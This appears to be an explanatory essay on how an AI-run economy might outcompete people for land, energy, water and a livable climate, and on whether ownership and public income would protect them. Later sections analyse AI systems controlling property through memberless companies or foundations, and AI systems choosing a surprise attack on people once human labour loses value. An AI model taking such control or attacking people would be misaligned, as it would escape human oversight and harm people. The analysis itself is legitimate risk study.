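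### Ethanol and the food prices of 2007–08

People have already bid against one another for crops on a large scale. From 2005, American law required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of biofuel, and Congress raised the targets in 2007. Ethanol producers used about 14% of the 2005 American maize harvest and about 30% of the 2008 harvest.

An ethanol plant can pay as much for maize as the fuel sells for, minus its other costs. When oil became more expensive, ethanol plants could offer more for maize, and cattle farmers and tortilla makers had to match them. Filling a 95-litre tank with pure ethanol takes about 225 kg of maize, which contains roughly the calories one person needs for a year, although about a third of the grain is recovered as animal feed. The price of maize rose from about $2 a bushel in 2005 to more than $7 in mid-2008. Wheat and rice prices also rose sharply, and people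 rioted over food in Haiti, Egypt and other countries.

Economists disagreed widely about how much of this was due to biofuels:

- White House economists attributed about 3% of the previous year's rise in world food prices to maize ethanol.
- The International Food Policy Research Institute attributed about 30% of the rise in grain prices between 2000 and 2007 to biofuels.
- Donald Mitchell of the World Bank attributed 70–75% of the rise in traded food prices between 2002 and 2008 to biofuels and their side effects.

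They were measuring different things. The White House estimated only the effect of maize ethanol on the price of all food, much of which contains no maize. The institute used a model to estimate what grain would have cost if biofuel production had kept growing at its earlier, slower pace. Mitchell worked out how much of the rise a weaker dollar and more expensive energy could explain, then attributed the rest to biofuels, including the effects of low grain stocks, speculation and export bans, which he thought biofuels had helped to cause.

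That last step is the most doubtful, because governments might have banned exports for other reasons. Rice, one of the crops they restricted most, is hardly used for fuel. A 2011 review for the US National Academies concluded that biofuels caused 20–40% of the rise in crop prices between 2007 and 2009. That estimate is easier to defend than either extreme.

Prices fell in late 2008 as the world went into recession, but biofuel production kept growing. Farmers adjusted over the following years. According to FAO, world cereal production rose by 27% between 2010 and 2024, mainly because yields improved.

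Our World in Data estimates that biofuels now take up 32 million hectares, an area that could supply all of the world's electricity if it held solar panels instead. The total rises to 61 million hectares when it includes land credited to animal feed made from the same crops. An industry group puts it at 112 million, and Our World in Data cannot fully explain the difference. Biofuels still affect food prices. Boursorama's *Prix alimentaires mondiaux (FAO)* (2026) reports that vegetable oils cost 20.2% more than a year earlier, and that European demand for biodiesel had helped support the price of rapeseed oil.

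Farmers already use 2–7% of the world's cropland to grow crops for fuel. This raised food prices, which hurt the poorest people most, but it did not cause a general famine. Biofuels are an imperfect comparison for machine demand, partly because governments set the biofuel targets and could lower them, and because the fuel went to human drivers. Demand from machines would have no such limit if it came from profitable firms that kept growing.

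### What data centres use now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. Their 2025 use was about 1.6% of the world's electricity. About half a million hectares of solar panels could supply that much, an area equal to 0.03% of the world's cropland. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 17% a year and all of it came from solar power, the panels would need an area equal to a tenth of cropland in about 37 years, though few industries grow that fast for so long.

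These amounts are small, and nearly all of them are used to serve human customers, who rely on data centres for banking and video as well as AI. They show how machines can compete with people for resources, but they are not evidence that people will go without food.

The competition is easier to see in local electricity prices. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and planned data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. The higher payments were expected to add about $16–18 a month to household bills in parts of Ohio and Maryland. Prices rose because demand grew while supply stayed nearly fixed, since new power stations take years to build.

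New data centres can lower electricity bills if the grid has spare capacity, because the cost of a grid is mostly fixed and more customers then share it. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Without spare capacity, new data centres push prices up, and some communities have opposed them for this reason (see *Whether people would notice and stop the decline*).

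Data centres also use little water compared with farms. The IEA estimates that they use about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. Farming uses about five thousand times as much.

A data centre could easily outbid a wheat farmer for water in a dry valley. Growing a tonne of wheat takes very roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water, including rain, so at about $180 a tonne the farmer earns about 18 cents per cubic metre. A data centre that evaporates two litres per kilowatt-hour can cool 500 kilowatt-hours of computing with a cubic metre. That electricity costs $16 at $32 per MWh, so paying $1 for the water would add only about 6% to the electricity bill.

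Farmers have lost water to cities in this way before. In Crowley County, Colorado, cities bought water rights from farmers in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of the county's irrigated fields dried out. The farmers who sold were paid well, but the farm workers and shopkeepers who depended on their farms had no water rights to sell.

### Whether abundance would remove the competition

The main objection to this premise is that advanced AI would make land, energy and water much more plentiful. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the economic effects of AGI, tells Rob Wiblin that people now use about 10¹³ watts, while sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5–10% of that sunlight would provide about a million watts per person, compared with the 100 watts a person gets from food.

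A million watts per person would be enough for each person to have 50,000 AI systems that used as little energy as a human brain. With that much available, nobody would need to go hungry because the Earth lacked energy. But machine owners could find uses for all of it. Energy use would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach that limit, which would take 234 years at 3% annual growth but only 26 at 30%. So how fast machines multiply partly determines whether an invention permanently eases the competition between people and machines or only delays it.

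#### Higher yields

Farmers could grow the same food on less land. Cereal yields have tripled since 1961, according to Our World in Data (2024), but African farmers harvest only 1.7 tonnes a hectare, compared with 4.2 worldwide. Scottish wheat farmers harvested 8.4 tonnes a hectare in 2024, more than twice the American figure, although the Scottish Government's *Cereal and oilseed rape harvest* puts that yield below the five-year average. Crops turn less than 1% of sunlight into plant matter, so AI-designed varieties might raise yields further.

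If yields doubled, farmers could feed the same number of people on half the cropland. If the area covered by solar panels grew 30% a year, panels would fill the other half in about 12 years, so the extra yield would only postpone the competition for land. At 3% growth, filling it would take more than a century, and yields might double again in that time.

Higher yields usually require more fertiliser, and making nitrogen fertiliser takes a lot of natural gas. FAO (2026) reported that high fertiliser and fuel costs were affecting farmers' wheat-planting decisions. Farmers who used more fertiliser to grow the same amount of food on less land would therefore be more exposed to competition for energy.

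#### Food without farmland

Some companies already make food from electricity. Solar Foods, a Finnish firm, uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, feeds the hydrogen to bacteria, and dries the bacteria into a protein powder. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take about 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At Our World in Data's yield, a hectare of solar panels would then feed about 225 people, compared with 16 for a hectare of wheat.

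At $32 per MWh, the electricity for one person's food would cost about $140 a year. The vats and the rest of the plant would cost extra. Vat-grown food would limit how far the price of wheat could rise, because hungry people would switch to it. But if machine owners drove up the price of electricity tenfold, the electricity for a year's food would cost $1,400.

This would permanently reduce the land people need, by a factor of about 14 in this example. It is not yet a practical way to feed many people, because today's powders are ingredients that cost far more than flour, and nobody has made a complete diet this way on a large scale.

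#### Desalination

Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours and costs roughly 50 cents to a dollar in total. A person needs 15 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, or about 5.5 cubic metres a year. Desalinating that much costs a few dollars a year, so drinking water near a coast should stay affordable for almost anyone with an income.

Desalinated water is too expensive for irrigating wheat. At 50 cents per cubic metre, the water for a tonne of wheat would cost $500, while the wheat sells for about $184. Most of the cost of desalination comes from building and running the plant. Electricity at $32 per MWh adds only about 10 cents per cubic metre. If robots built plants very cheaply, desalinated water might become affordable for some crops, but like food from bacteria, it would make people more dependent on cheap electricity.

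#### Industry in space

Moving machines off the planet would ease the competition most. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. He argues that there is little reason to keep computer chips on Earth, because they could do research in orbit and send back results such as designs for new drugs. He thinks the Earth's limited ability to shed waste heat would eventually put pressure on industry to leave (see *How the climate and air could become unfit for people*).

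Companies would have a commercial reason to leave Earth only once land and power here cost more than going into space. Until then, people would pay the same rising prices as companies. If power in orbit cost three times as much as power on Earth does today, machine owners might bid up the price on Earth until it nearly tripled. Above that price, new machines would go into orbit instead, provided companies could build there fast enough. People who owned land or shares could probably afford food at those prices, but people with neither might not (see *Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed*).

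## How the climate and air could become unfit for people

Nobody can buy a cooler summer or clean air for a whole town, so the environmental part of the fourth premise could be true even if people kept their wages.

### Why people cannot pay for a good climate

Suppose a power plant earns its owner $1 million a year, and its heat and fumes cost a billion people one cent each. The damage totals $10 million, so these people would gain by paying the owner $2 million to close the plant. But each person would save only a cent, whether or not they contributed, and collecting a billion tiny payments would cost more than the damage. So the plant would stay open even if everyone it harmed were rich.

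A government can tax or ban a polluting plant, and in the past the people who made such rules usually suffered from the pollution too. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shielded the ministers who signed the treaty from ultraviolet light along with everyone else. In an AI-run economy, the polluting firms might have no human staff and AI systems might write the rules, so the damage might not hurt anyone with the power to stop it.

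### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Light from a lamp warms the walls, and a moving car warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. This is also true of carbon-free energy, so *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls it only a temporary remedy for warming.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW). Spread over the Earth's whole surface, that is

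20 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, get the same figure and compare it with the 2.7 W/m² of heating from greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat is therefore a negligible cause of global warming today, although it already noticeably warms some large cities.

If energy use rose a hundredfold, to 2,000 TW, waste heat would add about 3.9 W/m², close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That rise in energy use would take about 200 years at 2.3% annual growth, slightly above the average since 1964, but about 18 years at 30%.

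Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by assuming that the Earth heats up until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, which gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (S × (1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming and Q is the waste heat per square metre. T₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 W/m², and A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The table uses this formula.

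| Energy use, compared with today | Waste heat | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.9 W/m² | 1.2 °C | 202 | 18 |
| 520 times | 20 W/m² | 6 °C | 275 | 24 |
| 1,080 times | 42 W/m² | 12 °C | 307 | 27 |
| 4,400 times | 172 W/m² | 42 °C | 369 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the Earth would start losing its oceans to space. Sherwood and Huber proposed that 12 °C of warming would make large areas too hot for people. They based this on the 35 °C wet-bulb limit, but later experiments found lower limits, which suggests that less warming would be enough.

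The formula probably underestimates the warming because it holds the rest of the climate fixed. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Including these effects, climate scientists expect doubling carbon dioxide to cause about 3 °C of warming, so a hundredfold rise in energy use might also cause about 3 °C. The oceans would delay the warming by perhaps four to seven years at 30% growth.

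#### Estimates that give much shorter times

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat could bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. Warming would pass 12 °C about 20 years earlier. But 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres, which account for a small part of total energy use. If only data centres grew that fast, their electricity use would take about 75 years to reach 2,000 TW. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from moving computers into orbit, which the paper discusses as a way around these limits.

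In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate that the world will pass a critical threshold in only 6.5 years. They count all the heat now building up on Earth as waste heat, but greenhouse gases trap most of that heat, which is about 35 times the energy people use.

Zhu and Zhu's argument about the limits of efficient computing is better supported. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and today's chips use roughly 100,000 times that minimum. Better chips could therefore do far more work with the same heat. But if computing grew by 30% a year, that growth would offset the entire improvement in about 44 years.

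### How far solar power would help

Solar panels use energy that was already reaching the Earth, so they heat the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to at most about 30% of the power they supply.

Real panels do worse, because they turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on bright desert sand that reflects 35 watts and absorbs 65. A panel in the same place might reflect 10 watts and absorb 90, of which 20 become electricity and later turn into heat elsewhere. In total, the panel would add 25 watts of heat while supplying 20 watts of electricity. On a darker wheat field that reflects 20 watts, the same panel would add only 10 watts of heat. Putting panels in deserts would spare farmland but warm the planet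 more than putting them on fields.

This is still much better than nuclear power. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 60 watts of heat for every 20 watts of electricity.

Land also limits solar power. At the yield that Our World in Data assumes, supplying 2,000 TW would take about 17.5 billion hectares of panels, more than the Earth's 15 billion hectares of land. A hundredfold rise in energy use would therefore require much better panels, panels at sea, or another source such as nuclear fusion. Nobody yet runs a commercial fusion plant, but Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen, to supply 2,000 TW for about 250 million years.

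### Greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases from fast industrial growth would probably cause dangerous warming before waste heat did. The air now contains about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before the Industrial Revolution. Reaching 560, double the old level, would require roughly 2,300 billion tonnes of further emissions, because plants and oceans absorb about half of what people emit. That would take nearly 60 years at today's rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, or about 11 years if emissions grew by 30% a year.

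Fossil fuels would last long enough for an AI-run economy to make the climate unfit for people. Nachtrieb and Smith list coal resources equal to about 900 years of the world's present energy use, although much of it would be expensive to mine. The economy might burn little coal if solar power stayed cheaper. Even then, its factories would release greenhouse gases that don't come from burning fuel. Chip plants, for example, clean their equipment with nitrogen trifluoride, which traps about 17,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

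Warming from greenhouse gases is also harder to reverse. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If people regained control of the economy after a decade of rapid growth, they would still have to live with its emissions or find a way to remove them.

### Toxic pollution

Critch and Tsimerman mention pollution that poisons people but leaves machines unharmed, without naming a substance or an amount. One candidate is carbon monoxide, which stops blood from carrying oxygen. About 1,000 parts per million can kill a person within hours but would not affect a motor or a chip.

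Poisoning the whole atmosphere with carbon monoxide would be very hard. It would take about 5,000 billion tonnes of the gas, which is more than the weight of a century of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate. Chemical reactions in the air also remove carbon monoxide within a few months.

It takes far less gas to poison the air in one place than to change the whole atmosphere. In 1984, about 40 tonnes of gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An economy that put chemical plants wherever land was cheapest, with no safety rules, could make many inhabited places deadly without changing the air elsewhere.

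Substances that last for decades can spread worldwide in small amounts. Researchers have found PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in chipmaking and many other industries, in rain as far away as Antarctica. Such chemicals seem more likely to damage health and fertility over many years than to kill everyone quickly.

Machine owners would also want to avoid some pollution, such as hydrogen sulphide, which corrodes the copper and silver in circuit boards at concentrations far too low to harm people. But filtering the air that enters a data centre costs less than cleaning the air of a whole region.

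### Oxygen

Machines do not need oxygen, which rusts their metal parts, so a machine economy would have no direct reason to preserve it. But the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, enough for everyone alive today to breathe for about 500,000 years even if plants made no more.

Burning fuel uses up oxygen, roughly a kilogram for every 13 megajoules of heat. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would consume about 49,000 billion tonnes, or 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A person at sea level would then get about as much oxygen per breath as someone at 300 metres gets now. People live permanently at 5,000 metres, where each breath contains little more than half as much oxygen as at sea level.

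Loss of oxygen is the least plausible of these dangers, and heat or hunger would kill people long before it did. If all plants died, the decay of the plants and of the carbon in the soil would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. Using up all the oxygen through rust would take more than a million years of steel production at today's rate. Owners who wanted to stop corrosion could seal their machines in nitrogen rather than remove oxygen from the air.

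### Sunlight blocked from space

Industry in space could cause the opposite problem. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun would capture far more energy than panels on Earth, but enough of them would leave the Earth cold and dark. Blocking about 3% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would cool it roughly as much as the last ice age did.

In *Welfare Biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drescher (2026) describes how quickly the Earth could lose its sunlight. The calculation follows a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so construction speeds up, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. The Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years and drops by a few per cent in the 28th, with most of the loss in the last two or three years. Plants then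 stop growing and the land freezes within months, although the oceans take centuries to freeze.

The 31 years begin only once machines can mine and build on Mercury without human help, and no machine can do this yet. The darkness also depends on the builders covering every direction around the Sun. Drescher estimates that leaving a gap for the Earth's light would reduce the collecting area by about 0.004%. This treats the Sun as a point, and allowing for the Sun's width raises the figure to about 0.7%, which is still small (see *Whether AI systems would choose to keep people alive*).

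### Whether machines would keep the Earth cool

The scientist James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, thought machines would protect it. In his 2019 book *Novacene* he imagined electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, replacing humans as the most intelligent life on Earth. He told Science Focus that in their own interests they would be "obliged to join us in the project to keep the planet cool". The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* explains that he expected them to conserve people because they would need living things to help with the cooling. Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) quotes his qualification that they would need us "initially at least".

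Warming would raise machine owners' costs only slightly. For each extra degree outside, an ideal refrigerator needs extra energy equal to about 0.3% of the heat it moves. Real ones need perhaps three times that, so each degree of warming might add 1% to a data centre's electricity use. Warming of 12 °C would add 12%, which an economy growing by 30% a year would make up in about five months.

Even with 42 °C of warming, the average air temperature would be 57 °C, still cooler than a working chip, so owners who considered only their cooling costs would have little reason to stop expanding at a temperature that people could survive. Each owner would also bear only a small part of the damage caused by the heat it released. If a thousand equal firms shared the planet, each would bear a thousandth of the damage it caused, so they would need rules to limit one another's heat, as people do.

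Lovelock's conclusion is more convincing if the owners cool the planet without limiting their own growth. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and sunshades in space as ways to cool it. Cutting the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 1.6% would offset the waste heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use. Published estimates suggest that enough particles to do this might cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

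Large machine owners might be willing to pay that. Suppose a tenth of the 2,000 TW went to computing, at $32 per MWh. The electricity would cost about $56 trillion a year, and each degree of cooling would save about $560 billion a year. A firm with a fifth of that computing would save more than $100 billion, so it might pay for the particles by itself, without help from plants or people.

But the owners might choose a temperature that suited machines better than people. If each degree of cooling saved money, they could profit from making the Earth colder, as long as their solar panels still got enough light. Cooling the planet by 10 °C would ruin most farming while cutting the electricity bill by about a tenth. The particles used for cooling fall out of the air within a year or two, so the heat would return quickly if the owners stopped replacing them. The particles also wouldn't reduce toxic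 pollution.

### Whether industry would leave the planet

Moving machines into space would remove their heat from the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Zhu and Zhu doubt that this would help much, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it and because launches use a lot of energy.

Getting rid of the heat seems manageable. A flat radiator at 70 °C gives off about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a 700-watt H100 would need about half a square metre of radiator and about five times that area of solar panels. The cost of launching and repairing the equipment is a more serious obstacle.

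Warming would do little to make space cheaper than Earth for industry. If electricity cost 20% more in orbit than on the ground, the extra cost of cooling on Earth would not make up the difference until the planet had warmed by about 20 °C. Expensive land or a tax on waste heat could drive industry into space sooner. If space became cheaper early enough, companies would leave while the climate was still tolerable for people.

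They might build both in space and on Earth. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would race to do so for fear of falling behind. At 30% growth a year, energy use would grow from 100 to 1,080 times today's level in about nine years, leaving little time to move industry to space. Power beamed down from orbit would heat the Earth just as fusion does.

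### Living in cooled buildings

People with money and reliable power could survive indoors even after 12 °C of warming, and machine owners would not have to stop expanding to make that possible. If cooling took an average of 500 watts per person, the electricity would cost each person about $140 a year at $32 per MWh. Cooling everyone on Earth would then take about 4 TW, which is a fifth of the energy the world uses now but only 0.2% of 2,000 TW.

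Food would be harder to protect. Researchers estimate that wheat yields fall by about 6% for each degree of warming, and with 12 °C of warming many farms would probably fail. People would need cooled greenhouses or food made from bacteria, both of which use far more electricity per person than an air conditioner.

People without an income could not afford the cooling or the food (see *Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed*). A power cut would also be much more dangerous if people depended on cooled buildings. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, people whose air conditioner failed might have less than six hours to repair it or find another cool room.

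## Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed

A retired couple without wages can still pay for food and air conditioning from a pension, rent from a flat they own or dividends on their shares. If people owned the farms, power stations and AI companies in the same way, an AI-run economy would operate for their benefit. Falling wages need not then leave anyone hungry, even if much of the rest of the argument were true.

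### The case that owners would be rich

Barnett and colleagues make this case with few reservations. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI systems and wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in a reassuring conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems that replaced every worker would still produce what people had produced before. The number of AI systems could also grow to trillions, while the human workforce takes decades to grow. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate, and they argue that the income from all this output has to go to somebody.

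One comparison for a fully automated economy is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens can receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month and retire as early as 50. After full automation, each human might have thousands of robots doing the work that migrants do in Qatar.

The comparison leaves out some reasons Qataris live well. The country sells a lot of natural gas, and its citizens control the police, the courts and the border, so they can send migrant workers home. People would need similar control over trillions of AI systems.

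Barnett and colleagues also draw on the history of child labour. Farming families once needed their children's work, but machines made adults productive enough to support them, and governments then built schools and banned most child labour. Public social spending in rich countries grew from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. Barnett and colleagues expect it to keep growing as AI makes countries richer. They doubt the rich could prevent this, since the rich have not managed to abolish progressive taxes or welfare so far. But these programmes grew while governments needed workers and soldiers (see *Whether people would notice and stop the decline*).

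By one calculation, if US tax revenue rose tenfold along with GDP, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about 13% of the larger GDP, compared with about 5% of GDP for Social Security, the public pension system, today.

Revenue would not rise tenfold by itself, however. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

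maximum share = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Taxes on labour could raise at most 37.5% of GDP when capital's share of income (α) is 40%, but only 4.8% when it is 95%. These figures assume that ε, which measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise, is 1, a value chosen for illustration. The money for pensions would still exist, but governments would have to collect it from the owners of capital.

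### What it would cost to feed everyone

The cheapest healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026). The figure is in purchasing power parity dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. That is about $1,560 per person a year, or $12.8 trillion for 8.2 billion people. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion in the same units, so a healthy diet for everyone would cost about 6.1% of it.

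If output grew G-fold and food became P times as expensive compared with other goods, the share would be

share of output = 6.1% × P ÷ G

| Price of food, compared with other goods | Output as today | Output 10 times larger | Output 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10 times higher | 61% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 times higher | More than all output | 61% | 6.1% |

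Food would therefore be easy to afford in a much larger economy unless its price rose about as fast as output. Part of the price might rise that fast, because rents rise in step with output in the formula Barnett used for Epoch AI. If land, energy and water made up 20% of the cost of food, as in the earlier example of a loaf, and their prices rose as fast as output, they would still cost about 1.2% of output however much the economy grew. People also need housing, water and medicine. If those cost three times as much as food, supporting everyone at today's prices would take about 2.4% of the output of an economy ten times as large.

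These calculations support Barnett and colleagues' claim that the world could afford to feed people, but they don't show that it would. According to the World Bank, about 2.7 billion people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, although world output was worth 16 times what a healthy diet for everyone would have cost.

### Who owns the world's capital and land

Barnett and colleagues think that even small investments would pay for a comfortable retirement once AI had made the world rich. They accept that people with almost no capital might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

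Most people live elsewhere, and many own very little. The richest tenth hold three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, hold more than 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995.

Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a person in the poorer half of the world owns about $7,550 on average. Invested at 5%, that would bring in about a dollar a day. If that wealth grew tenfold along with the economy, it would bring in about $10 a day, enough for a healthy diet unless food became more than 2.4 times as expensive. But a poor family's wealth is more likely to be a house, tools or a few animals than shares in a chipmaker, and the average includes many people who own nothing.

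Farmland is also concentrated. FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) states that the largest tenth of landholders operate 89% of it. That figure counts a hectare of dry Australian pasture the same as a hectare of rice paddy, and the average holding is about 1,757 hectares in Oceania but 0.8 hectares in eastern Asia. Wikifarmer's *0.1% of the world's farms control more than half of all farmland* (2026), citing the same research, gives an average of 56% when each country counts equally. The richest tenth of rural people hold 60% of farmland by value and the poorer half hold 3%, according to CIRAD's *A new report reveals land inequality is worse than we thought*.

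A small farm might protect a family better than a small portfolio of shares. At the average African cereal yield of 1.7 tonnes a hectare, one hectare produces enough calories for seven or eight people. According to the Wikifarmer article, there are nearly 500 million farms of less than two hectares. If the families on them kept their land, they could grow much of their own food whatever happened to wages.

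Many landholders have no document proving the land is theirs. FAO reports that rights are formally documented for only 35% of the world's land, and that 1.1 billion adults think they may well lose some or all of their land or housing within five years. In Mali and Niger, the largest tenth of landholders have all the documented land. Investors have bought or leased at least 26.7 million hectares of farmland in large deals since 2000. A family without a document could lose its field in such a deal and receive none of the money.

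People with neither land nor shares would depend on their governments. Taxes and transfers narrow income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and North America, according to the World Inequality Lab, but a government can redistribute only what it can tax. Malawi, for example, has no large AI company to tax, and most of the profits from AI might go to shareholders in California.

Money would then have to cross borders. Development aid comes to about a third of 1% of world output. If the world economy grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, that share, spent entirely on food, would feed roughly half of humanity. However, the World Inequality Lab estimates that poorer countries now pay richer ones about three times the amount of today's aid in income on investments and loans.

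### Whether people would keep their share

Korinek suggested that people could also fall behind AI systems that saved a larger share of their income. Suppose that capital earns 10% a year, a family spends 6% of its capital each year, and the rest of the economy grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, the family's capital has grown sevenfold while the economy has grown 117-fold.

The family can buy seven times as many phones as it could at the start, or seven times as much of anything else whose price hasn't risen. But if the price of land had risen as fast as the economy, the family could buy only 6% as much land as before. Because growing food takes land, the family's share of all wealth matters for food in a way that it doesn't for most other goods. The family would be safer if it had owned a field from the beginning and kept it.

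People can also lose control of property that still belongs to them. Google sold its first shares to the public in 2004, but its parent company, Alphabet, did not pay a dividend until 2024. Google's founders have long been able to outvote all other shareholders. Ordinary shareholders could still make money by selling their shares. If AI systems ran most companies and reinvested all the profits, people might have to sell shares to buy food, and they would own less after each sale. The main buyers might be AI-run funds.

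Shareholders can vote for higher dividends or new managers, but they have to know when to do so. A pension saver today can read a company's accounts, or pay an accountant to do it. If AI systems made millions of decisions a day for reasons that no accountant could follow, owners would need other AI systems to check those decisions, and they would have to trust the systems doing the checking.

### Whether an AI system can own property

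No country is known to treat an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic persons" as a possible status for the most advanced robots, but the European Commission did not propose a law to create it. Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Britain's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an AI system could not be named as the inventor on a patent.

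An AI system might be able to control property through a company, which is already a legal person, without becoming one itself. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that someone could set up an American company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would in effect control the company's bank account and could use it to buy a farm. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept a company without members, and the idea is largely untested.

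Foundations could be a more ordinary way for an AI system to control a company. The watchmaker Rolex belongs to a foundation and has no outside shareholders to pay. Human trustees run the foundation, but they could follow an AI system's advice on every decision. A ban on AI personhood would not prevent that, but a rule requiring companies and foundations to have human owners or beneficiaries might.

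### Whether property rights would survive

A farmer keeps a field only as long as somebody will remove trespassers. In an AI-run economy, machines might do most of the work of police officers, court clerks and soldiers, and people might be unable to enforce their rights without the machines.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that owners can be safe even when they are too weak to defend their property. Retired people could rarely win a fight against the young, yet the young do not seize their savings, partly because robbing one group of owners would make the others nervous. AI systems that traded with one another would also need contracts and property. If they took people's land, each system might fear losing its own property next.

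American history suggests that property can be secure for one group and not for another. In 1887 Congress began to divide the land of Native American tribes into individual plots and sell settlers what it called the surplus. Many Native American families later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, but this did not make settlers doubt their own titles to land. A person with a small farm could also lose it over unpaid taxes if machines raised the value of the land and the government taxed it at that value.

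In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems had the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. People can delete or retrain a system with no rights whenever they like, so it has little to lose by attacking them, and people who know this have a reason to attack first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 2 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now suppose that trade under enforceable contracts gives each side 5 more as long as both keep the peace. Each then gets 7 from peace, compared with 4 from attacking alone, so a side that trusts the other to keep the peace has no reason to attack.

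With the same numbers, a surprise attack would become the better choice for AI systems if they no longer needed human work and gained only 1 from trade, because peace would then be worth 3 to them and an attack 4. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would therefore work best while people still had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value because of comparative advantage, but that value could become very small.

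Giving AI systems property rights could also make people go hungry sooner, even without any violence. An AI system that can own land can buy it from people who need money, and in Korinek's model people die out if machines come to own all the land. A legislature could let AI systems own money, chips and factories but not farmland or water, although the systems would then lose some of the gains from trade that are supposed to give them a reason to stay at peace with people.

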